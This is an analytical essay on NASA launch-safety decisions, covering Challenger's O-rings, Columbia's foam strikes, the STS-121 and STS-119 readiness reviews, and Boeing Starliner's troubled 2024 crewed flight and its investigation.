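The commission concluded that poor communication contributed to the accident. Moore, Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and the director of the Kennedy Space Center testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said that NASA would not have launched below 53°F if they had known. The commission also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to resolve serious problems among themselves.

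This account fits the night before the launch well, but the previous summer less well. On 19 August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every known case of O-ring erosion. They said that the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint was "most critical", but that it was safe to keep flying. Headquarters let the flights continue. The commission found that the briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. Aldrich said that the briefing had bypassed his office, but his superiors had organised it. The officials' statements about what they would have done are also weak evidence, because they made them after seven people had died.

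The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA staff had followed their own rules on the 1983 waiver. She concentrates on the people who did know about the damage, and calls what happened to them normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept as normal what it first treated as a warning. This can happen without anyone lying or knowingly taking a gamble. Engineers find unexpected damage, analyse it and give a reason why it is tolerable. The next flight returns safely, which seems to confirm the reason, and they judge later damage against the new standard.

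On this view, people don't report what they consider routine, which would explain the silence at the 51-L review without a cover-up. Better communication might not have helped much, because Marshall would have passed on its reassuring conclusion along with the data, as it did in August 1985.

One objection to Vaughan's account is that many engineers never accepted the damage as normal. On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in a memo that a field joint could fail the same way as the 51-B nozzle joint and kill the crew. In October Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" and told colleagues that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals. Those who found the damage acceptable were mostly those who approved the flights, which suggests that authority and schedules mattered as much as shared habits. However, Boisjoly's testimony partly supports Vaughan. He said he had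 been comfortable with continuing to fly in normal conditions because tests showed that the O-rings kept contact during the first 170 milliseconds.

Vaughan's finding that staff followed the rules also fits the 1983 waiver better than the 1985 constraint. Mulloy did not apply the test in the 1980 memo, and Marshall did not report the constraint to Level II as NASA required.

Deviance is also much easier to recognise after an accident. Engineers revise their expectations all the time, and most surprises turn out to be harmless, so the idea has little practical use without a way to tell learning from drift while flights are still succeeding. The O-ring record contained one sign of drift seven months before Challenger was lost. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and had since lowered the figure to 0.070. On 51-B, the gas removed 0.171 inches.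 The flight landed safely, but the calculation that NASA had used to justify flying with eroded O-rings had failed.

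## Columbia's foam strikes and dissent in later reviews

After Challenger, NASA flew 87 more missions before it lost another crew. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up while returning from mission STS-107 because a piece of insulating foam had made a hole in its left wing during launch. Foam had been hitting orbiters since the first flight in 1981, although NASA's requirements forbade it. Three months before the accident, managers had reviewed a similar foam loss and approved the next launch with a rationale that one of them later called "lousy".

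### A requirement that no mission met

The Shuttle's external tank held liquid hydrogen at −423°F and liquid oxygen at −297°F. Without insulation, thick ice would have formed on the outside and broken off at launch, so workers sprayed most of the tank with an inch or two of foam. They shaped thicker pieces by hand around some fittings. These pieces included the two bipod ramps, which covered the forward struts that joined the tank to the orbiter.

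Under the original specification, "No debris shall emanate from the critical zone of the External Tank" before or during ascent, apart from material that normally wore away in the heat. The orbiter's designers relied on this, so they had to make its tiles and wing panels withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds. A light press of a thumbnail could leave a mark. After Columbia's first flight, technicians replaced more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have found it hard to clear the launch if they had known how much debris the tank would shed.

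The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that debris had damaged the orbiter on every mission, leaving an average of 143 gouges per mission. NASA kept the requirement and dealt with each incident separately.

| Flight | Foam loss or damage | How managers dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches from the left bipod ramp | Closed the anomaly after repairs to the orbiter |
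| STS-32R, January 1990 | Five holes in the tank's foam, the largest reaching the left bipod ramp | Closed it, and made small holes in the foam to let trapped gas escape |
| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches from the left bipod ramp | One office called it an "accepted flight risk", another "not considered a flight or safety issue" |
| STS-56, April 1993 | Tile damage over a large area | Called it "in-family", meaning within the experience base |
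| STS-87, November 1997 | 308 hits on the orbiter, 109 of them over an inch | Modified the foam over nine flights, then declared the loss "acceptable" |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches from the left bipod ramp | Did not log an anomaly |

The repairs after STS-7 made the orbiter fit to fly again but did nothing to keep foam on the next tank. Once managers accepted repairs as a way to close the problem, they treated foam loss as a maintenance matter that affected how long an orbiter took to prepare. In 1992 NASA for the first time launched a mission while a foam anomaly from the previous flight was still open.

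The two labels from STS-50 contradicted each other. NASA defined an "accepted risk" as a real threat that engineers understood and thought unlikely to recur, while a problem labeled "not a safety-of-flight issue" posed no threat. Managers used both labels for the same foam for the next ten years.

The maintenance view was defensible. A 1990 study by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback put the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per mission and attributed about 40 percent of that risk to debris, which implies that debris damage to tiles would destroy an orbiter about once in 2,500 flights. But the study was about tiles, and the foam that led to Columbia's loss hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing.

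NASA had also had a serious warning in December 1988, when debris from a booster's nose cap knocked a tile off Atlantis on STS-27R. The skin underneath happened to be a thick aluminium plate for an antenna, and the commander, Robert Gibson, thought the heat might otherwise have burned through. NASA changed the nose cap material and closed the issue.

### An action instead of an anomaly

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds after Atlantis lifted off on STS-112, foam from the left bipod ramp hit the ring that joined one of the boosters to the tank, leaving a gouge about 3 inches deep in the ring's insulation. The group that reviewed launch film recommended logging an in-flight anomaly, as managers had done for every earlier bipod loss they knew about. The Program Requirements Control Board, chaired by Shuttle programme manager Ron Dittemore, decided against this and instead gave the tank's project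 office an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix.

Unlike an anomaly, which had to be dealt with before the next launch, an action only had a due date. The control board first set it for 5 December, after STS-113's planned launch on 10 November, and later postponed it until after the planned end of STS-107, so NASA was prepared to fly both missions before hearing why the foam had come off.

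Managers had reinterpreted the observation so that the usual launch block no longer applied, without changing the debris requirement or granting a new waiver. This also made the problem harder to see later. Programme rules did not require readiness reviews to discuss an open action, and the STS-107 review documents do not mention the foam. NASA's problem database included only foam strikes that managers had declared anomalies, so a search for a trend would have missed this one.

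### Testing the flight rationale

At the STS-113 readiness review on 31 October 2002, Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented a flight rationale that fitted on one slide.

Smelser first argued that neither the ramp's design nor the way workers made it had changed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found this was false, because the design had changed with the 76th tank. Even if true, it was a poor reason to fly, since an unchanged ramp could fail the way the last one had. Smelser also noted that the workers who applied the foam each had over 20 years' experience, but equally experienced workers had made the ramp that came apart on STS-112.

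Another line gave the probability of losing ramp foam as "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The investigators remarked that the probability was just as high as before. Smelser concluded that the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk". This compared the next flight with earlier ones but did not establish whether those had been safe.

The main argument was that foam had caused no "Safety of Flight" damage in 112 flights, including three with known losses of bipod foam. Most of those flights provide little evidence about the damage a large piece of foam can do. Three harmless losses are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a chance as high as 63 percent that such a loss destroys the orbiter. Smelser offered no analysis of why the foam had come off or what it would do to a wing.

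NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramps would keep their foam. It counted only the 61 flights since the last bipod loss it knew of, which left out three earlier losses. It also treated the two ramps as equally likely to fail, although nobody had ever seen the right one lose foam. One loss among the 122 ramps on those flights gives roughly the 99 percent figure. Investigators who reviewed the film found that the left ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures. Excluding Columbia's last flight, the rate was still about 8 percent.

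The head of the safety office questioned Smelser's rationale, and the review classified the foam loss as an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". This was the more honest label, but engineers did not change the tank or update the hazard report on debris. The foam loss also did not meet NASA's definition of an accepted risk, since nobody fully understood it and it had just recurred.

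### The Node 2 deadline

In 2001 the International Space Station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA had to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. The plan centred on launching a station module called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. By 2002, meeting that date required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date.

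STS-113 was also due to bring home a station crew who would exceed their agreed limit of 180 days in orbit if the mission slipped beyond early December, and an in-flight anomaly could have delayed it that long. By December 2002 the schedule had no spare time left, and managers privately expected Node 2 to be one to two months late.

NASA's senior managers denied that there was undue schedule pressure, while many in the workforce said there was. The investigators believed the workforce, but wrote only that the deadline "may have begun to influence" the foam decision. They had no testimony that anyone tried to save time by assigning an action instead of declaring an anomaly. The timing still makes the deadline a likely factor, and a deadline can influence managers without their noticing.

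### Engineers who had to prove danger

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds into the flight, foam from the left bipod ramp hit the wing. The foam weighed 1.67 pounds, according to *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006), and engineers estimated its speed at about 750 feet per second. Those figures give an impact energy of about 14,600 foot-pounds, more than two million times what the orbiter's designers had planned for.

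Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers cancelled a request that had already reached the Defense Department and asked the engineers to show a "mandatory need". Without the pictures, the engineers could not show that the wing had a hole. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had "inverted" the burden of proof, as Thiokol's managers had done before Challenger.

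Managers had an analysis that seemed reassuring. Boeing's engineers used a program called Crater, which tended to predict more tile damage than tests produced. But Boeing had checked it only against pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger. The mismatch appeared near the bottom of the presentation slide, under a title that described the test data as showing "conservatism".

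Linda Ham, who chaired the management team during the flight, asked to see the rationale from the STS-113 review. She had attended that review in October and had not objected to the rationale. On 21 January she wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Most of her questions were about whether the strike would delay STS-114, whose launch preparations she was due to manage.

Thiokol's engineers wrote increasingly worried memos before Challenger, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found nothing similar about foam before Columbia's launch. Normalization of deviance is a better explanation for the foam than for the O-rings, because there is little sign that managers overrode people who knew better until after the foam hit the wing.

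### An independent technical authority

NASA's safety staff were badly placed to object. The programmes they oversaw paid for much of their work. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the Shuttle programme and headquarters, and was expected to give an independent assessment of activities they were also responsible for.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted its proposed engineering authority to be funded directly by headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only the authority would be able to grant waivers. It would also verify launch readiness and "decide what is and is not an anomalous event". Under that last power, Dittemore's control board could not on its own have classified the STS-112 foam loss as an action rather than an anomaly.

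The investigators took the idea partly from the US Navy, whose reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. In the Navy's submarine safety programme, managers could not adapt a requirement without approval from two separate organisations. The investigators also drew on the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checked Air Force launches. Those launches failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. These comparisons are weak evidence for the reform, because submarines, military rockets and commercial rockets differ in many other ways.

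Independence alone would not have been enough. The misleading 99 percent figure came from the headquarters safety office, which was outside the Shuttle programme. NASA had also never tested what bipod foam would do to the front edge of a wing, so an independent authority would have needed the money and staff to run that test.

### STS-121: two votes against

NASA removed the bipod ramps after the accident. On the next mission, in July 2005, a one-pound piece of foam came off a wind deflector on the side of the tank, and NASA removed the deflectors too. Engineers were still worried about the 37 ice-frost ramps, which insulated the brackets holding pipes and cables to the tank. They tested a new design in a wind tunnel, but it failed. In April 2006, SpaceNews reported, Administrator Michael Griffin announced that the next mission, STS-121, would fly with the old design.

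The largest piece of foam known to have come off an ice-frost ramp weighed 0.09 pounds. In computer models, pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and, in the worst case, cause catastrophic damage. The programme formally classed the risk as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that a disaster was probable over about 100 flights of this design. According to Harwood, no Shuttle had ever launched with a system in that category, which NASA defined as unacceptable.

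About 20 senior officials voted at the readiness review that ended on 17 June 2006 (Kestenbaum, NPR, 2006). Chief engineer Chris Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor voted "no-go". In a joint statement published by NASA (2006), they argued for redesigning the ramps before the flight but said the crew could return safely.

O'Connor thought the risk was "just barely" unacceptable. He worried that foam could make a hole the astronauts could not repair, in which case NASA would lose the orbiter. *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes a stronger warning from a group of propulsion engineers at three NASA centres, who wrote that a "catastrophic outcome could easily happen in the life of the program".

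Griffin did not think the ramps belonged in the unacceptable category. He also argued that a foam strike would not stop Discovery from reaching orbit, where the crew would have time to look for damage and then attempt a repair or shelter on the space station. The station could support nine people until another Shuttle or Russian Soyuz capsules brought them home. Columbia's last mission was not going to the station.

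The shelter plan protected the crew less than it first appeared to, because the rescue Shuttle would have launched with the same ramps. O'Connor acknowledged that there would be no time to redesign them and that NASA would have to decide whether to risk a second launch.

Griffin also argued that time was short, because the Shuttle was due to retire in 2010 and NASA needed it to finish the station. He accepted that losing another orbiter would end the programme, but judged that waiting for a new ramp also threatened the station. If "probable" meant an even chance over 100 flights, the risk would be about 0.7 percent per flight and 11 percent over the roughly 17 remaining flights. Griffin planned to use the old ramps for only the first few of those.

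This decision was defensible given the risk to the crew, but more doubtful given the risk to the orbiter. Griffin had announced it two months before the review, while the engineers were still divided, so the review influenced it less than the formal vote suggests. Discovery launched in July and returned safely, but we can learn almost nothing about a risk of this size from one success.

Dissent worked much better than it had in 1986. Scolese and O'Connor both wrote by hand on the flight certificate that they were "no-go" but did not object to proceeding, given the options for protecting the crew. Normally a dissent would have gone to a higher-level review, but Griffin was already in the room and formally accepted the risk there, so O'Connor added that he would not appeal. NASA also kept the ramps' risk classification instead of changing it to make the launch look acceptable.

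However, Griffin treated the two officials as advisers. "Advisers advise," he said, in remarks collected in *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained* (Kelly, 2006). He argued that if every launch needed unanimity, NASA would not need an administrator. An authority that the administrator can overrule has less power than the accident investigators had wanted. But someone has to settle disagreements, and Griffin did so publicly and gave his reasons.

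### STS-119: three reviews for one valve

On 14 November 2008, as Endeavour climbed to orbit on STS-126, flight controllers noticed too much hydrogen gas flowing from one of its engines. Each engine had a valve that controlled the flow of this gas, which kept the hydrogen tank at the right pressure. The other valves compensated and the mission succeeded. An X-ray on 19 December showed damage to the poppet, the tapered plug that moves up and down inside the valve, and engineers then found that a piece had broken off.

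NASA worried more about the piece missing from the valve than about the loss of flow control, because a fragment could puncture a hydrogen line. It had only twelve flight-certified valves and could not quickly buy more. *STS-119 SSP FRR meeting concludes* (Bergin, 2009) reported that the Shuttle programme's own review in January had set Discovery's launch for 12 February, on the one condition that its valves be replaced. But the replacement valves could also be cracked.

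*Getting to "Yes"* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013) describes the three agency reviews that followed. At the first, on 3 February, engineers from Johnson said they did not understand the gas flow around the poppet well enough to estimate how likely it was to break. The poppet had failed from fatigue, or repeated stress. Electron microscopes could find small cracks, but only after technicians polished the metal, which invalidated the valve's certification and could upset its balance. NASA had shut down the facility that could have retested the valve.

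The second review, on 20 February, lasted nearly 14 hours. New results arrived during the meeting, and a chart of safety margins still had entries marked "to be determined". Gene Grush, a participant, then got a phone call from the Stennis Space Center in Mississippi, where engineers had been firing fragments at pipes to see whether the pipes would puncture. He learned that the fragments were made of the wrong material. They were softer than a real piece of poppet, so the good results no longer showed that the pipes were safe.

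Bill Gerstenmaier, who chaired the meeting, spoke near the end about what a delay would mean for the station and the Shuttle schedule. Some people took this as pressure, and others as useful context. He gave the groups 40 minutes to confer and then polled them. Thiokol's managers had used a similar break in 1986 to reverse their engineers' recommendation. At this meeting, the engineering and safety organisations said the flight rationale was inadequate, and NASA postponed the launch without setting a new date.

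The evidence used to clear the flight came largely from eddy-current inspection, which uses a changing magnetic field to find cracks in metal. Engineers had first dismissed the method because the available probe head seemed too large for the valve. Charles Bryson, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, tried it on a poppet and got promising results. He then worked with a team from the Johnson Space Center, which had a more sensitive instrument, on a method that did not require polishing the poppet.

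Engineers had also found that some of the smaller cracks grew slowly. Together, these findings supported the argument that if a valve passed the inspection, any crack too small to detect should not grow enough to break the poppet in a single flight. To cover the possibility that the poppet broke anyway, engineers ran impact tests, calculated a fragment's path through the pipes and assessed the risk. Since the argument depended on what the inspection could miss, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center's *STS-126 MPS#2 GH2 Flow Control Valve Broken Poppet* includes a study of how reliably the inspection detected cracks.

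Technicians fitted Discovery with three valves that had passed inspection. Bergin (2009), in *PRCB boosts FRR opportunity to approve March launch for STS-119*, reported that a programme meeting had worked through the risk assessments two days before the final review, so the reviewers did not have to absorb them as they came in. They approved the launch on 6 March. The engineers in 2009 could explain how the part failed and had inspected the valves that would fly, whereas Smelser's rationale in 2002 had relied on past flights and an unchanged design.

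Kohut and Cohen wrote for NASA's magazine and relied on participants, so their account was likely to be favourable. Joyce Seriale-Grush, another participant, told a colleague that saying "no" felt much better than it used to, because "people listened to us". The vote supports her account, but managers had wanted to launch before mid-March to avoid a Soyuz flight to the station on the 26th, and Discovery lifted off on 15 March. NASA therefore never had to decide whether to accept a further delay that would have disrupted the rest of its schedule.

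## Starliner's crewed test flight in 2024

In June 2024, NASA cleared Boeing's new Starliner capsule for a crewed test flight with a known helium leak and a thruster problem it had not solved. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew the capsule to the International Space Station for a planned stay of about eight days, and five of its thrusters failed on the way. NASA decided in August to bring the capsule home empty, and the two astronauts spent 286 days in space. This was a much more disruptive decision than NASA's refusal to launch STS-119 in February 2009, which delayed that mission by only a few weeks.

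### Thrusters, valves and helium

Astronauts ride in Starliner's crew module, which lands under parachutes. The attached service module does not return to Earth. It has four external housings, called doghouses, with seven small thrusters in each, according to Spaceflight Now's *Further delays of Starliner's next flight* (2025). These thrusters steer the capsule near the station and keep it pointing the right way during the deorbit burn, when larger engines normally slow it enough to drop out of orbit.

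Eight helium manifolds, or sets of pipes, supply the pressure the thrusters need. Oxidiser reaches each thruster through a valve whose poppet has a Teflon seal. If the pressure in a thruster's combustion chamber goes outside a preset limit, the flight software switches that thruster off, much as the Shuttle's computers shut down an engine that had crossed a redline.

Before Starliner first flew, tests had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for. On the first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, a clock error made the capsule fire its thrusters far too often. Ten of them failed, and the capsule never reached the station. During a countdown in August 2021, 13 of the 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut, delaying the second flight by many months. The capsule reached the station in May 2022, but three more thrusters failed.

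In a February 2026 letter to staff, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman wrote that NASA and Boeing had investigated each problem, but not thoroughly enough. He complained that investigators often stopped at the direct cause and applied a fix, or accepted the problem as an "unexplained anomaly" (NASASpaceflight, 2026). Some of the diagnoses were wrong. A closed anomaly no longer holds up the next flight, even if nobody has explained it, so Starliner's thrusters could fail on two flights in a row without stopping the third.

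### The case for launching

NASA scrubbed the first crewed launch attempt on 6 May 2024 because of a faulty valve on the rocket. Engineers then found helium leaking past a rubber seal the size of a shirt button in the plumbing of one of the capsule's thrusters. Managers moved the launch to 17 May, then to 21 May, 25 May and 1 June. NASA added another readiness review to examine the rationale for flying.

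Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, argued that the leak was isolated and that the crew could survive it getting worse. No other thruster was leaking, and an analysis suggested that the others would not start. AIAA's *Helium Leak Presents No Safety Threat to Boeing's Starliner Capsule* (2024) reported that Starliner could still fly safely if the seal failed completely, which would make the leak 100 times larger. According to SpaceNews, Mark Nappi, Boeing's programme manager, said the leak was "really not a safety-of-flight issue", almost the same label that shuttle managers had used for foam.

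The first argument proved wrong. Two more leaks appeared on 5 June, the day Starliner launched, and controllers found a fourth after it docked. By the end of the mission, seven of the eight manifolds had leaked. Investigators blamed badly sized O-rings and a seal material that the oxidiser degraded, so the leaks had a common cause. Seals that degrade slowly can look sound for a while, so the lack of other leaks in May was weak evidence. The second argument held up better, since the capsule kept enough helium to dock and return.

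While studying the leak, engineers found a design flaw. Starliner was certified to perform its deorbit burn with two of its larger engines, four of them, or eight small thrusters. If it lost two helium manifolds in neighbouring doghouses, it might be unable to fire all eight small thrusters, and so lose a backup. NASA and Boeing worked out a way to deorbit with four small thrusters and two shorter burns, and Wilmore and Williams tried it in a simulator.

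Stich called this "a pretty diabolical case". The Space Review reported that it made up less than 1 percent of the possible combinations of failures in the propulsion system. But some combinations are much more likely than others, so that share is not the probability of the case. Suppose each manifold has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a flight. A particular pair will both fail about once in 10,000 flights if failures are independent, but once in 100 if a single shared fault causes every failure. The assurance about the deorbit burn therefore depended on the leak being an isolated fault, which it wasn't.

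The overheating thrusters were a greater danger, and NASA accepted the risk that some would fail again. According to *We failed them*, The Space Review's account of the later investigation, investigators wrote that NASA did so "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues" and so misjudged how serious the problem was.

The schedule may explain why nobody had settled the question in the two years since the previous flight. For 41 of the 60 months before the launch, Starliner was within six months of a planned launch date. Isaacman counted more than thirty scheduled launch attempts and blamed them for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". When a launch always seems a few months away, managers have little reason to start a year-long test programme, even if the launch eventually slips by more than a year. The investigators found that being constantly close to launch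 had restricted risk-reduction work.

### Losing control near the station

Starliner approached the station on 6 June, with Wilmore flying it by hand after thrusters began to fail. NASA's flight rules set out in advance what to do when something goes wrong during a mission. With two thrusters out, one more failure could have left Wilmore without full control of the capsule, and the rules required the crew to abandon the docking. NASA waived them, according to Jalopnik's *Astronauts Lost Control Of Boeing Starliner While Docking With International Space Station*, which draws on an interview Wilmore gave to Ars Technica.

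Two more thrusters then failed, and Starliner lost full control in six degrees of freedom (movement along three axes and rotation about each). It could no longer move forward, and its control of pitch and yaw was worse. Controllers in Houston told Wilmore to take his hands off the controls while they reset the thrusters remotely. After two resets, enough thrusters worked for Starliner to dock. In all, five thrusters failed and the team recovered four.

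This waiver was easier to justify than the decision to launch. Stopping the countdown would have kept the crew safe on the ground, but retreating from the station, like docking, required working thrusters. The investigators concluded that backing away or heading straight for Earth could have worsened the thruster problems and put the crew in more danger than docking did. Isaacman agreed that the team had "appropriately challenged" the flight rules. Still, every option was risky by then. WOGX's *Boeing Starliner* (2026) quotes NASA's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, as later saying, "We almost did have a really terrible day."

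After the docking, Nappi said that the thrusters had "worked great" and that conditions in the software had switched them off. Nappi was reinterpreting the shutdowns as the result of a faulty limit rather than faulty hardware, which was a reasonable idea to check. Engineers had also suspected that the pressure sensors were overheating and giving false readings, but ground tests soon made them confident that they were not. Further tests in July showed that a hot thruster did lose thrust.

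### A summer of tests

NASA had planned to bring the crew home on 14 June but kept postponing the return, first by days and then by weeks. Ken Bowersox, NASA's head of space operations, said in an update collected in NASA's *Uncrewed Starliner Undocks from Station for Return to Earth* that the station gave NASA "the luxury of time". Engineers also wanted to learn as much as they could while Starliner was docked, because they would not get the service module back.

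Engineers at the White Sands Test Facility in New Mexico fired a thruster built for a later Starliner, simulating two flights to the station and five returns. It lost thrust much as the thrusters in orbit had. When they took it apart, they found that a Teflon seal had swollen and was partly blocking the flow of oxidiser. Heat could also turn the oxidiser to vapour before it reached the combustion chamber. The swelling surprised Stich, who said it had "upped the level of discomfort", according to The Space Review's *Starliner's uncertain future*.

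A test firing of the docked capsule's thrusters in late July looked more encouraging. Every thruster performed normally except the one that controllers had never recovered. Another, which had fallen to 80 percent of its rated thrust, was back at 98 percent. But nobody could inspect the seals in orbit or say how much more use they could take. The White Sands thruster had also had problems at a different temperature and after a different number of firings, so Stich could not be certain it had the same fault as the capsule's thrusters. Engineers were most worried that thruster failures and helium leaks would combine during the return and leave the capsule unable to hold its position for the deorbit burn and re-entry.

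Boeing thought the crew could come home in Starliner. On 2 August it supported this with test results and about 100,000 computer simulations, a number it had first announced as a million. The number mattered less than the model, because running a simulation more times does not add physics that the model lacks. Bowersox said that Boeing was confident because of its experience and its belief in its hardware. Other people rated the risk higher because they were "worried that we don't know for sure". Both groups had the same test results but disagreed about how much the gaps in them should count.

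### Who had to prove what

Some people involved with Starliner told investigators they felt that, in the summer of 2024, NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. One said that arguing against the majority was like "pushing a rock uphill". People who wanted to stop the launches of Challenger and Atlas-Centaur 67 also had to show that flying was dangerous.

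How managers ran the meetings made this harder. Technical teams said they had too little time between meetings to analyse data. The mission management team published no agendas, so people went to every meeting in case it was the one that decided how the crew would return. The investigators also found that some managers at NASA and Boeing presented data so optimistically that it came across as lobbying.

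NASA had to decide by late August because SpaceX's Crew Dragon, the other capsule it used for astronauts, needed Starliner's docking port to bring up the next crew on a mission called Crew-9. NASA had already delayed Crew-9 from 18 August to 24 September to allow more time for the decision.

At the final review on 24 August, NASA polled organisations including the station and commercial crew programmes, flight operations, the engineering, safety and medical authorities, and the directors of four NASA centres (SpacePolicyOnline, 2024). All of them voted to bring Starliner back empty. Boeing was willing to support a return with or without the crew. Stich explained the decision to reporters: "There was just too much uncertainty in the prediction of the thrusters."

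The roles were reversed from 1986, when Thiokol's engineers advised against a launch and NASA's managers challenged them. This time Boeing was confident that Starliner could bring the crew home, and NASA decided against it. The unanimous vote makes that decision look more certain than it was. Bowersox described it as very close and had realised only in the previous week that the crew could not return on Starliner. Wayne Hale, the former Shuttle manager, was "a little surprised" that nobody voted the other way.

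### The flight home

Starliner undocked on 6 September and landed in New Mexico just after midnight. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reported that two service module thrusters got hotter than expected during the deorbit burn but kept working. NASA had disabled the software for switching off thrusters that appeared faulty.

One of the crew module's 12 thrusters also failed. Stich said, correctly, that a backup had prevented any loss of performance, but the investigators pointed out that the backup was the last thruster able to control that axis and that losing it would have killed anyone on board. The leading theory, according to SpaceQ (2026), is that leftover propellant reacted with carbon dioxide and corroded the thruster.

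Starliner landed safely, but it was one fault away from disaster, so the landing did not prove Boeing right. The thruster that failed had a different design from the ones engineers had tested that summer. NASA had refused to fly the crew because of one uncertainty, and that decision also protected them from a problem those tests could not have revealed.

### The investigation

NASA appointed an independent team in February 2025 and published the team's 312-page report on 19 February 2026, with many technical details blacked out. For the organisational findings, the team interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to engineers. Several mentioned unprofessional behaviour without being asked. "There was yelling in meetings," one said, and another described "probably the ugliest environment" they had worked in.

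This contradicts what officials said at the time. In September 2024 Stich denied that there had been "a yelling screaming kind of meeting" and described the discussions as tense but technical. That August, Kent Rominger of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA from outside, had said that people were speaking up and "being listened to". Panel members had been allowed to sit in on decision meetings, where they could hear objections but would have found it harder to notice people who had given up raising them. People may also have come to remember the discussions more negatively, but the number who volunteered similar complaints makes the later account more believable.

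The investigators named three root causes:

- NASA had taken a hands-off approach to the contract and did not know enough about Starliner to certify it.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, and its thrusters could operate outside the conditions it had qualified them for.
- NASA's commercial crew programme wanted two successful providers and accepted more risk to get them.

NASA also admitted that it should have classified the flight as a mishap in 2024. It had not done so partly out of concern for the programme's reputation, and the programme had at first investigated itself. NASA's most serious category, Type A, applies if damage exceeds $2 million or a spacecraft unexpectedly departs from controlled flight. Isaacman said the cost had passed the threshold "by a factor of one hundred". Type A covers the loss of Challenger and Columbia, but also a recent accident in which a NASA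 aircraft landed with its wheels up and nobody was hurt, so the classification is weak evidence of how close Starliner's crew came to dying.

Charlie Precourt, another member of the safety panel, argued that declaring a mishap or a close call soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had authority over the crew's return. Shuttle managers similarly did not log the STS-112 foam loss as an anomaly in 2002. Isaacman was not in charge in 2024 and had less to lose by criticising the decisions made then, but the panel had publicly raised the missing classification two months before his letter.

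Boeing did not dispute the findings. It said it had made "substantial progress" on the technical problems and "significant cultural changes" in the 18 months since the flight, and that it still supported having two providers. NASASpaceflight noted that Boeing's statement did not address Isaacman's criticism of the leadership.

### The conditions for another crew

In February 2026 Isaacman promised that no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. NASA also had to carry out the appropriate recommendations from the investigators' list of 61. These conditions were stricter than the 2024 flight rationale, under which a crew flew with the heating problem unsolved. Isaacman also refused to keep setting "endless target launch dates", and NASA did not fly the uncrewed mission it had planned for April.

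By June, NASA and Boeing had closed 22 of the flight's 28 anomalies, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). NASA had also replaced some of the commercial crew programme's leaders, the Miami Herald reported. The next flight, now due in January 2027, will carry cargo and no crew. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) describes new thermal barriers, parts that carry heat away from the thrusters, and software that fires them less often. In ground tests, these changes lowered thruster temperatures by about 100°F.

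Boeing has also begun redesigning the poppet, but the new valves will not be finished until after the cargo flight. Astronauts are due to fly with them in mid-2028. The cargo flight will let engineers measure the heat in orbit without risking a crew, but it cannot test the new valves, so NASA's approval for the crewed flight will depend on testing them on the ground.

### Why NASA could say no

The August review worked as a safety gate should, because NASA refused to proceed on incomplete evidence even though the contractor wanted to. The review before launch failed. NASA had known about the heating for years but flew two people anyway, and they reached the station only because controllers restarted four thrusters. Much of the same management team was responsible for both decisions, so a difference in culture cannot easily explain the different results.

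Managers had stronger evidence of a problem in August than in May. In May, they had an analysis suggesting that the leak was isolated. By August, five thrusters had failed in flight, and engineers had reproduced the loss of thrust and seen the swollen seal. The crew also had somewhere safe to stay while NASA ran those tests, which Columbia's crew did not.

Having Dragon as a second spacecraft mattered most. NASA removed two astronauts from Crew-9 to free seats for Wilmore and Williams, who returned on Dragon in March 2025. Dragon had a different manufacturer and different thrusters, so Starliner's fault was no reason to distrust it. For STS-121 in 2006, by contrast, the rescue vehicle would have been another Shuttle with the same foam ramps. Without Dragon, NASA would have had to look for seats on a Russian Soyuz or accept the risk of returning the crew on Starliner, which its engineers could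 not estimate well.

NASA's desire for two providers had also helped to cause the problem. Isaacman said that staff routinely believed the programme's managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched". NASA acknowledged that the goal had influenced its engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission. Managers could bring the capsule back empty without giving up that goal. Boeing got its capsule back and more flight data, and the administrator at the time, Bill Nelson, said he was "100%" sure that Starliner would carry astronauts again. Voting against a crewed return would have been harder if it had meant cancelling the programme.

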